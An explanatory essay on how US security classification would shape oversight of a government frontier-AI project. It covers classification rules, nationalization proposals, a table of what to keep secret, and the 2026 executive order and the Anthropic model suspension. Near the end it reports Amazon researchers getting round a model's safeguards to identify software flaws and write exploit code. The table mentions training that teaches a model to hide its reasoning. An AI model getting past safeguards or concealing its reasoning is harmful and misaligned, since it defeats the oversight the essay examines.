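# Security classification and the oversight of a government AI project

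## What would a secret government AI project be, and who would be expected to check it?

In a government AI project, a state develops frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of their time, in its own laboratories or through companies it controls. No such project is publicly known. As of December 2026, private companies, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models, and governments mostly buy, test and regulate them. Since 2024, though, some advisers, researchers and politicians have urged the American government to take over some or all of this work. Some fear that China will steal or overtake the work of private laboratories, while others think the technology is too dangerous to leave to a few firms. The most common comparison is to the Manhattan Project, the secret program in which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

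Such a project would almost certainly classify much of its work. Officials would formally mark information as damaging to national security if released, and only people with security clearances could see it. Classification keeps information from foreign spies by keeping it from nearly everyone, including many of the people a democracy relies on to notice when a government program is failing, breaking the law, or serving the wrong person. Most of the concrete proposals are American and would use the American classification system.

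### How American classification works

Presidents, not Congress, write most of the rules on classification, so a president can change those rules without a vote. The current ones are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). In August 2026 the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that supervises the system, cited that order as the definition of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which Congress placed under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Lauren Harper notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. In the 1990s a bipartisan commission proposed that Congress legislate for the rest, but Congress largely ignored it. The *Annual Report to Congress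 for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) of the Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress set up in 2000, still treated structural reform only as a subject of study.

Information is classified at one of three levels, depending on the harm an official expects from a leak. A leak of Confidential information would damage national security, a leak of Secret information would cause serious damage, and a leak of Top Secret information would cause exceptionally grave damage. The official must have authority to classify, either from the president or by delegation, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. On a plain reading, two of these would cover most of an AI project, namely scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems and projects.

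Another condition is that officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. On its face, this excludes research that a company does for itself with its own money, however dangerous the results might be in the wrong hands. A state takeover of AI development would therefore make that research eligible for classification. A government contract has the same effect on whatever the contractor produces under it.

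One classification decision can spread quickly to many documents. A senior official makes the original decision and records it in a classification guide. Anyone who then copies, extracts or summarizes the information must carry the marking forward. This derivative classification requires no classifying authority. Harper reports that in 2017, the last year for which ISOO published government-wide counts, there were 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original. In an AI laboratory, a single guide entry on training methods could require staff to classify every experiment log and internal memo that touched on them. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if putting them together reveals something new.

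The Obama administration's order limits what officials may classify. They may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They may not classify basic science with no clear relation to national security, and they are supposed to leave information unclassified when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Most secrets get an expiry date, ten years away by default and up to 25 if the official thinks it necessary. Ten years is a long time in AI. In December 2016 nobody had yet published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The executive branch enforces these limits itself. The rule about doubt gives nobody a right to go to court, and appeals go to a panel of executive branch officials and then to the president.

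To see classified information, a person needs a favorable eligibility decision (commonly called a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information for their work. The need-to-know requirement accounts for much of the day-to-day restriction, because a Top Secret clearance doesn't entitle anyone to read all Top Secret files. Executive branch officials decide who has a need to know, so an outsider who wants to check a program must first persuade one of them that checking it counts as a need.

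Special access programs, used for the most sensitive work, limit access more tightly than their classification level alone would. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only the director of national intelligence, the attorney general, the secretaries of defense, state, homeland security and energy, or their principal deputies may create one. They are supposed to do so only when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal rules will not protect it, and to keep the number of people with access reasonably small. An agency head may restrict access within the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone for extraordinarily sensitive programs.

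The levels and access rules describe how tightly the government holds a secret, not whether outsiders know the secret exists. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", with one sentence on disruptive capabilities and a note that details are available at a higher classification. That is a known secret, so a senator can demand a briefing on it and a reporter can start making calls. Outsiders don't know that a deep secret exists, so they don't think to ask about it. Defense officials run some special access programs as "unacknowledged", which means they will not confirm that the programs exist.

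A large AI project would probably be a known secret as a whole, because gigawatt data centers and the hiring of well-known researchers are hard to hide. Particular capabilities, or uses of them, could still be deep secrets. Size does not guarantee exposure, however, as the Manhattan Project built entire towns and concealed what they were for.

### Three forms, and which of them exist

A government could build AI models in its own laboratory, merge the companies that build them under its control, or pay those companies to do the work under classified contracts.

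No government has announced a state laboratory that trains frontier models, but the United States Department of War, which the Trump administration renamed from Defense, has requested money for computing infrastructure that could be used for such training. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", about 13 percent of a $350 billion package. MeriTalk, a trade publication, described a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". The department has bought its AI chips piecemeal, in disconnected clusters, and considers this wasteful. It wants government-owned infrastructure with regional computing centers that support "a strategic training core", more computing beside the military's combatant commands, and containerized units for use in the field. Some of the money would also go to facilities that contractors own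 and operate.

Other reported figures are smaller and probably cover parts of the same plan. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, put the "AI Arsenal initiative" at $29.5 billion. The Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* traced $4.2 billion through the procurement accounts. It also found that the program had received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026, and that the procurement money depended entirely on reconciliation, a special budget procedure separate from the annual appropriations. So this was a request to fund a new program, not yet a working laboratory. "Training" can mean adapting a purchased model or building one from scratch, and the department's description mentions no frontier model of the government's own. Still, the government would own the computing, which is the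 sort a state laboratory would need.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a merger of companies under state control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the merger might happen through the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts that promote the national defense. If officials used those powers to claim the computing power needed to train frontier models, nobody outside the project could train one. The companies would still exist legally but would lose their independence. She writes that the text of the act appears to allow this, but that people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the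 courts.

Nothing of the sort has happened, but there has been much talk of public ownership of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported that in June 2026 President Trump, who had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, was planning to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them. Stan added that no legal mechanism for this existed. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting 5 percent.

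Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes all of these. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, and argues that both leave officials to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. That may be right about competition, but the two look quite different when it comes to secrecy. A 5 percent shareholding brings in dividends but seems unlikely to provide the control that classification requires. Half ownership is a closer call, and outright ownership would clearly be enough. Nobody had taken that last step by October 30, 2026, when Ackerman (2026) argued for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

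Secret government AI projects already exist in the form of classified contracts, at least for using AI. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will put their systems on the military's classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic is absent because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use, as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* on May 1, when the list had seven companies. A month later, Trump called for deeper partnerships with AI companies in a presidential memo and told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. The Congressional Research Service's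 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security, issued the same month, under which the government reviews some models before release.

The contracts with the eight companies are for deployment. The firms train their models commercially and then install them on secure government systems, and their research remains their own. No public record shows a classified contract to develop a frontier model. The $2.4 billion deterrence line could fund one or something else, but readers can't tell which from the budget.

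### The proposals for going further

The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security implications of economic relations with China. In its annual report, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse, the commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years, and a manifesto by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had brought it into the mainstream that June.

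In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), two brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, tried to work out how a secret government AI project would operate. They spent twelve months on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory executives and constitutional lawyers. They start from espionage, holding that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory and that the Chinese government may at any given time know more about OpenAI's advances than the American government does. They want data centers designed for security from the start, and a project that uses each new capability, as it arrives, in offensive operations against rivals. They leave open whether the government should nationalize the laboratories or contract with them. Much of the evidence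 comes from anonymous insiders, which makes the strongest claims hard to weigh. The public version also redacts some passages and randomizes the length of each gap so that readers can't guess the missing words.

Harris and Harris list oversight among four main challenges, alongside supply chains, security at the laboratories and loss of control over the AI itself. They write that superintelligence would concentrate power in ways that traditional checks and balances were not designed for. They want mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no single person or group can use the technology unchecked, and later an "offramp" that gives ordinary Americans the economic benefits.

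The nuclear analogy is awkward for that purpose. American launch procedures guard well against a rogue officer, but the president alone may order a nuclear strike. A chain of command also settles who gives orders to whom, but it doesn't reveal those orders to anyone outside it.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized project is a good idea and asks how to make one safer. She mainly proposes a board of technical experts, to which Congress would give legal authority to approve or block steps such as training a new model. She also proposes audit staff beyond the usual government kind, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a dissent channel in which a surrogate speaks for an engineer who wants to stay anonymous. Her proposal is more specific than the Gladstone summary. But reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, selected executive officials,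 the internal auditors and the risk team, and not to Congress.

### Who would check it

Inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies and report to the agency head and to Congress, are an important internal check, as is ISOO, which can inspect how agencies classify information. But these offices are part of the executive branch, and a president determined to get around them has considerable power to do so. Outside the executive branch, the legislature controls the money, can summon officials and can change the law. Courts can rule that the government has acted illegally. Outside researchers can test AI systems and find faults that the developers missed or chose not to disclose. The public, informed by the press, can vote a government out.

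None of these has a clear view of private AI companies today. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs" and that laboratories crack down on staff they suspect of talking to it. A government project would at least need money from Congress and would fall under inspectors general, which is more than most private laboratories face. The fair comparison is with this patchy oversight, and oversight of a government project could be better or worse.

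To do its job, each of the four checks needs four things:

1. It must know that the program exists.
2. It must see enough detail to judge what the program is doing.
3. It must understand what it sees.
4. It must be able to act on its judgment.

Outsiders can't begin to check a deep secret because they don't know it exists. The "AI-Enabled Deterrence" budget line shows the public that there is something to check and how much money is involved, but almost nobody can learn what that money buys.

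People tend to forget that overseers must understand what they are shown, which is harder with AI than with most subjects. A legislator might read, in a secure room, that a model had passed all its safety tests, and have no idea whether the tests were any good. The people who could judge the tests are mostly outside researchers, who may have no clearance and no recognized need to know.

Even when every other condition for oversight is met, the people who see a problem may be unable to act on it. A legislator who learns something alarming in a closed briefing may not be free to tell the colleagues whose votes would be needed to stop it. A researcher may be certain that a system is unsafe but have no power over it.

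The checks also depend on each other. Legislators often learn of a problem from the press. A court needs a plaintiff, and people can't sue over an injury they don't know about. Researchers rarely have authority, so their findings matter when voters or lawmakers act on them. A rule that withholds information only from the public will therefore also weaken legislators, courts and researchers, even if they formally keep all their powers.

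## Which parts of frontier AI work need to be secret, and which can stay open?

How well overseers could monitor a secret AI project depends on what officials choose to classify. They would have good reasons to classify some of the work, because a foreign government could do real damage with what it stole.

### What a rival would gain

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the most valuable thing to steal. Whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it, which costs far more than running it. The thief could also remove the safeguards and run the model where its developer can't monitor it or switch it off. The files run to terabytes, but as AI Frontiers explained in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), anyone with unrestricted access could copy them easily.

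Stolen training methods might be worth less than stolen weights at first but more over several years. These methods include the choice of data, the order of training stages, and the tricks that keep a large run from failing. A rival would still need the chips, but it could skip the failed experiments and reuse the methods on every later model, while stolen weights soon go out of date. Methods are also harder to guard, since a researcher can take the main ideas to another job without copying a file.

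A rival who saw the project's test results would learn what its models can do, such as whether they can break into a particular kind of network. The rival could then prepare defenses, or work on a capability it now knows is possible. Results that describe how testers got past the safeguards would also help criminals.

Recent evidence suggests that rivals badly want American capabilities. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, published an advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It describes billions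 of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) across millions of requests since late 2024. The agencies believe that distillation let the firms develop their models much faster and more cheaply, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. A joint House report released in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

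The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have the end date wrong. Outsiders can notice the discrepancy because the agencies published the advisory instead of classifying it.

The firms in the advisory got answers from models that American companies were selling, often through resellers that hid who was asking. They did not need stolen weights or leaked documents, so classifying the weights would not have stopped them. Refusing to sell access would have, so a government project that served only cleared users would have a real security advantage over a commercial laboratory, but the public would lose the use of the model.

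The research organization RAND has described five levels of security that AI developers can use to protect model weights from theft. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable spy agencies, which can assign more than 1,000 people to an operation. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that SL5 rules would apply only to the most sensitive components, since most laboratory work doesn't require reading the full weights. A project could keep its weights in an isolated data center and still publish what tests it ran and what went wrong.

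Protection does not always require classification. In his June memo on guarding frontier models, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), Trump told agencies to offer willing companies help with personnel vetting and threat intelligence. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), issued in August, lists theft of American technology among the main threats but warns against protections that slow innovation too much. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) also highlighted this concern about keeping researchers productive.

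### How the United States has divided secret science from open science

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was harvesting university research. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academies study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The resulting report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but little of it through universities or open publication.

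President Reagan built on that finding in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. The Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* interpreted this as an attempt to end the practice of keeping foreigners away from unclassified research by stamping it "sensitive," a label with no basis in the classification rules.

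Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, but it has an exception for restrictions under other laws, the best known of which are export controls. Physics Today called this a loophole and quoted a covering memo in which Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, reminded agencies that they could still use those laws to control unclassified information. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also noted the exception.

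The directive also covers only research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and it excludes proprietary research and industrial development. It would protect a federally funded university paper on a new training method but not a frontier laboratory's unpublished recipe. The ban on classifying basic research with no clear relation to national security adds little protection, since an official could connect almost any frontier AI result to national security.

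Nuclear weapons law works differently. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their materials is restricted from the moment someone creates it until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to decide to classify it. The government has argued that the rule binds even private citizens who have never seen a classified document. Ordinary classification can't cover research that a company funds itself, so anyone who wanted to stop private laboratories from publishing might ask Congress for an AI version of the nuclear rule.

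The government tried to enforce the born-secret rule against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb, largely from unclassified documents and interviews, and *The Progressive* planned to print his article. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article. No higher court ever decided whether the rule is constitutional.

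Knowing a bomb's basic design doesn't give anyone the materials or engineering skill to build one, so Morland's defenders went a little too far when they took the episode as proof that no real secret was left to protect. But the case showed how hard it is to suppress an idea that several people can work out independently. AI researchers in many countries and companies work on similar problems, so training methods under a born-secret rule would probably leak faster than nuclear secrets did.

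The government can also restrict private research through the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If a defense agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the inventor paid for all the work. More than 5,000 such orders have been in force in recent years. The act would cover little of a frontier laboratory's training recipe, since companies usually keep recipes as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

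Cryptography may be the closest precedent to AI, because it is mathematics with academic, commercial and military uses. Until the 1970s, few people in the United States outside the NSA worked on it. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, and researchers at MIT followed with the RSA cipher. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned an engineering society that talks at a coming conference might break arms export rules, but the researchers went ahead. The next year the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but backed down within months after he protested publicly.

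Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group that included NSA representatives and academics recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, but the arrangement faded. Open cryptography later protected online banking and shopping, which strengthens the case for openness. But the NSA's worry was also reasonable, since criminals and foreign governments can now use very strong ciphers.

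### Why AI fits these rules badly

These rules work best when officials can tell military research from civilian research, but AI companies often sell the same model to military and civilian customers. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, even though Trump's memo was likely to shut the company out of other government work. In the memo, Trump told agencies to prefer commercial or open-source AI where it suited the mission, and to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. He allowed agencies to develop AI internally when commercial products did not meet their needs.

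Timing causes a second difficulty. Reagan's directive asks an agency to decide on classification before it pays for research, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A general-purpose model might turn out to be unusually good at finding flaws in military software. Officials would then have to either classify work that many people had already seen or leave a dangerous result in the open.

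Safety findings are harder still, because a good description of a danger can also be instructions for causing it. Suppose testers find that a series of questions gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. Other laboratories need that finding to check their own models, but a terrorist could use it too, and a rival government would learn something about the model's knowledge of biology. Trump's memo requires agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels" before publication "where appropriate", which leaves the difficult choices to officials. The memo also ordered a classified annex, so part of the policy is secret.

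Classification would also shrink the pool of people who could do the work. AI Frontiers cited an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might never pass a background check. In January 2026 the Trump administration's Department of War barred fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies and expanded its checks for foreign influence. Those measures restrict who does the research but leave the results open.

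### Sorting the work item by item

The table takes the case of a government laboratory that has finished training a model and must decide what to classify. The last column is a judgment, and reasonable people could change several of its entries.

| Item | Harm from disclosure | What overseers lose from secrecy | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A rival gets the whole model and can remove its safeguards. | Very little, if independent testers can run the model. | Secret |
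| Training recipe | A rival avoids failed experiments and reuses the methods. | Outside experts can't spot risky shortcuts, such as training that teaches a model to hide its reasoning. | Details secret; computing used and safety measures open |
| Dangerous-capability test questions | Developers can train models on the answers, and some questions contain hazardous knowledge. | Nobody outside can judge whether the tests were hard enough. | Secret, with samples published and the full set open to cleared independent testers |
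| Review thresholds | A developer can aim just below the line, and rivals learn what worries the government. | Nobody outside can tell whether officials should have reviewed or stopped a model. | Open, except for technical details about weapons |
| Test results | Rivals learn the model's strengths and weak points. | Legislators and voters must take officials' word that the model is safe. | Summary for each risk open; details secret |
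| Document stating how the model should behave | Users may look for loopholes. | Nobody outside can see whose orders the model should follow or what it should refuse. | Open |
| Safety incidents | A report may expose an unrepaired flaw or a secret operation. | Overseers miss patterns of failure, and officials can hide mistakes. | Prompt reports to overseers; publication after repairs |
| Budget and existence | Rivals learn the scale of the effort, though satellites may show much of it. | Outsiders don't know there is anything to check. | Existence and total budget open; detailed spending secret |

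The weights can clearly stay secret. Overseers don't need to read them, since the numbers mean almost nothing to a person, and independent testers can learn a lot by running the model on the project's own computers. The behavior document, however, should be public almost in full. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs, and a government's version would reveal something even more important, such as whether the model would refuse an illegal order from a president.

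It is harder to decide whether test results should be secret, because there are strong arguments for both secrecy and openness. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials in the George W. Bush administration called the detainees at Guantánamo Bay the "worst of the worst" but classified the risk assessments for each prisoner. Elizabeth Goitein testified to a Senate committee that leaked assessments later showed no recorded reason for many of the transfers to the camp (*Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2023). An official who announces that an AI model is safe while classifying the tests asks for the same sort of trust. Publishing a result for each kind of risk, without the prompts or the exact scores, would let outsiders check those results against later events.

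The strongest reason for delaying an incident report is that someone could exploit the flaw before engineers fix it. After the fix, that reason no longer applies, but the temptation to hide the incident remains. In a 1947 memo, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, instructed staff to classify any document about radiation experiments on people that might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Goitein, who works on national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, quotes the memo. Current rules forbid classifying documents for those reasons, but people outside the program could not detect a violation without seeing the document.

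Budget secrecy can outlast any plausible reason for it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) released the total intelligence budgets for 1997 and 1998, then insisted that figures from as far back as 1947 stay secret. An AI project's detailed accounts could reveal which chips it was buying or which capabilities it was pursuing. A single annual total would reveal much less, but would still let Congress and voters see that the project existed and whether it was growing.

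### How much do officials overclassify?

A sensible division like the one in the table works only if officials classify what needs protection and nothing else. They almost certainly classify far too much, though nobody has a reliable figure for the excess.

Rodney McDaniel, a senior official on Reagan's National Security Council, estimated that only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. A top Pentagon official under George W. Bush put overclassification at 50 percent. The estimate most relevant to AI came from a 1970 Pentagon task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz, which thought officials could usefully cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90 percent.

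Goitein cites all of these, but the officials' figures appear to be impressions, and they can look more independent than they are. For example, she also mentions a former Reagan official who blamed turf protection for up to 90 percent of classification, but her footnote shows that this was McDaniel again. Seitz's estimate is more than fifty years old. Still, the officials' estimates come from people inside the system, who had little to gain by exaggerating.

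In *POGO Testifies about Costs of Overclassification and Government Secrecy*, Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported that agencies decided 814 challenges to classification in 2015 and overturned the original decision, in whole or in part, in 411. He concluded that agencies wrongly choose secrecy more than half the time in such cases. But people tend to challenge the decisions that look worst, and a partial reversal could mean releasing a single paragraph. There was also only about one challenge for every 60,000 derivative decisions, going by the 2017 count. The challenges show that agencies admit many mistakes when pressed, but not how common mistakes are overall.

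The incentives make a high error rate plausible. An official who releases something sensitive can lose their career or face prosecution, while a former FBI official told researchers that "no one ever got in trouble for over-classifying". The current rules allow punishment even for careless overclassification, but Goitein points out that agencies have no regular way of finding the offenders. Classifying by default also saves time. Former staff in the defense secretary's office admitted to classifying virtually all of their drafts because they had no time to review them.

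Officials also classify information for reasons that have little to do with caution. A retired intelligence official noticed that unclassified papers sank to the bottom of the pile, so a classification marking made both the paper and its author look important. Former intelligence officers said that the CIA had moved some information to a higher classification so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it. Another former CIA officer said that a standard way to deal with a critic of an operation was to classify the operation into a channel the critic had no access to. A manager in a secret AI project could do the same to a safety researcher who kept asking for a delay.

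Goitein and Amey campaign for less secrecy, and their examples span about eighty years of government. Those examples may overrepresent bad decisions, because a correct decision to keep something secret rarely gets attention. But the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks also found that excessive secrecy had made it harder for agencies to share information that might have helped them anticipate the plot. An AI project could make the same mistake if a team that found a dangerous behavior in one model could not warn the team training the next.

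How much of the work stays open would depend largely on the wording of the project's classification guide. Agencies had more than 2,000 guides in 2017, many of them hundreds of pages long, and some leave almost everything to the reader's judgment. Under one State Department guide, staff were to classify information about certain international disputes if releasing it might "inflame emotions". If an AI guide covered anything that "reveals model capabilities", careful staff would have to classify even the work that the table leaves open.

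## How much of the US government's review of AI models is already secret?

The United States has no known secret laboratory for frontier AI, but since June 2026 the government has reviewed some private companies' strongest models before release and kept much of that review out of public view. These reviews are the closest available evidence of how officials would handle secrecy in a government AI project, but the comparison is imperfect. The companies own the models, train them with their own money, and can complain publicly about what officials ask of them, which a government laboratory could not do. The record also covers only a few months under one administration, so it can show what these officials withheld when they had a choice, but not what another government would do with its own models.

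Before June, CAISSI, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, did most of the testing (it was called CAISI until the administration renamed it later in the year). It has roughly 30 staff and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. On May 5 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A few days later CAISSI deleted the announcement. The White House had asked it to, on the grounds that the announcement would conflict with an executive order President Trump was planning to sign, according to Hadas Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*.

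### What the executive order classifies

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, and its text is public in the Federal Register (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Much of it concerns the defense of computer networks. Section 3, on the release of frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a review.

The agencies had to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and War Department officials. The order never mentions CAISI. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has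 a consulting role in designing the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about a particular model.

Agencies are supposed to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director. That phrase most naturally means the decision to designate a model, but Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, took it to cover sharing results too. On either reading, nobody has to announce which models the NSA has designated.

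The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building would qualify, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often count them back from the later public release. A previous draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

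Section 3 ends with a clause stating that the section does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. This only stops officials from citing Section 3 as the source of a licensing power, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue officials just for departing from it.

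The order classifies only the benchmarking process. For the framework, it requires protection of the companies' confidential information and intellectual property, but it does not classify the framework's text or require anyone to publish it.

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. Merve Hickok criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), but she accepts that publishing the tests would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Some tests could not be public under any policy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave CNN the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, which outsiders can't easily measure.

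Hickok objects that developers without clearances may not learn how their own company's model scored on the government's tests. Security staff who protect power grids and banks from the attacks those tests measure may not learn the scores either.

### The June suspension

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's account of the Journal's story. CAISSI could keep testing models and working with other agencies. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

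That concern explains holding back details about the strongest American models better than it explains silence about foreign ones. The two CAISSI reports Budd cited in his June 26 letter were both about DeepSeek, and he credited such reports with warning American businesses away from unsafe Chinese systems. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing and asked only that CAISSI publish "to the extent possible".

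On the day of the Journal's report, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the company received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for the Wall Street Journal, said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that the order was the first known case of its kind.

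The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as lawyers noted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They thought the likeliest authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular activity. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms exporting chips to China and does not make them public, but it had never issued one this broad. So officials could already act in private without using classification. Users noticed this time because a popular product vanished. If the letter had arrived before the launch and Anthropic had kept quiet, outsiders might never have heard of it.

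Most of what the public knows about why the government acted comes from Anthropic. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. The administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the flaw look small, and the government published nothing that would let an outsider judge how serious it was.

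Anthropic also reported that CAISSI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISSI was under instructions not to publish, so the public learned the researchers' conclusion from Anthropic.

In a letter of June 26, the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet these commitments.

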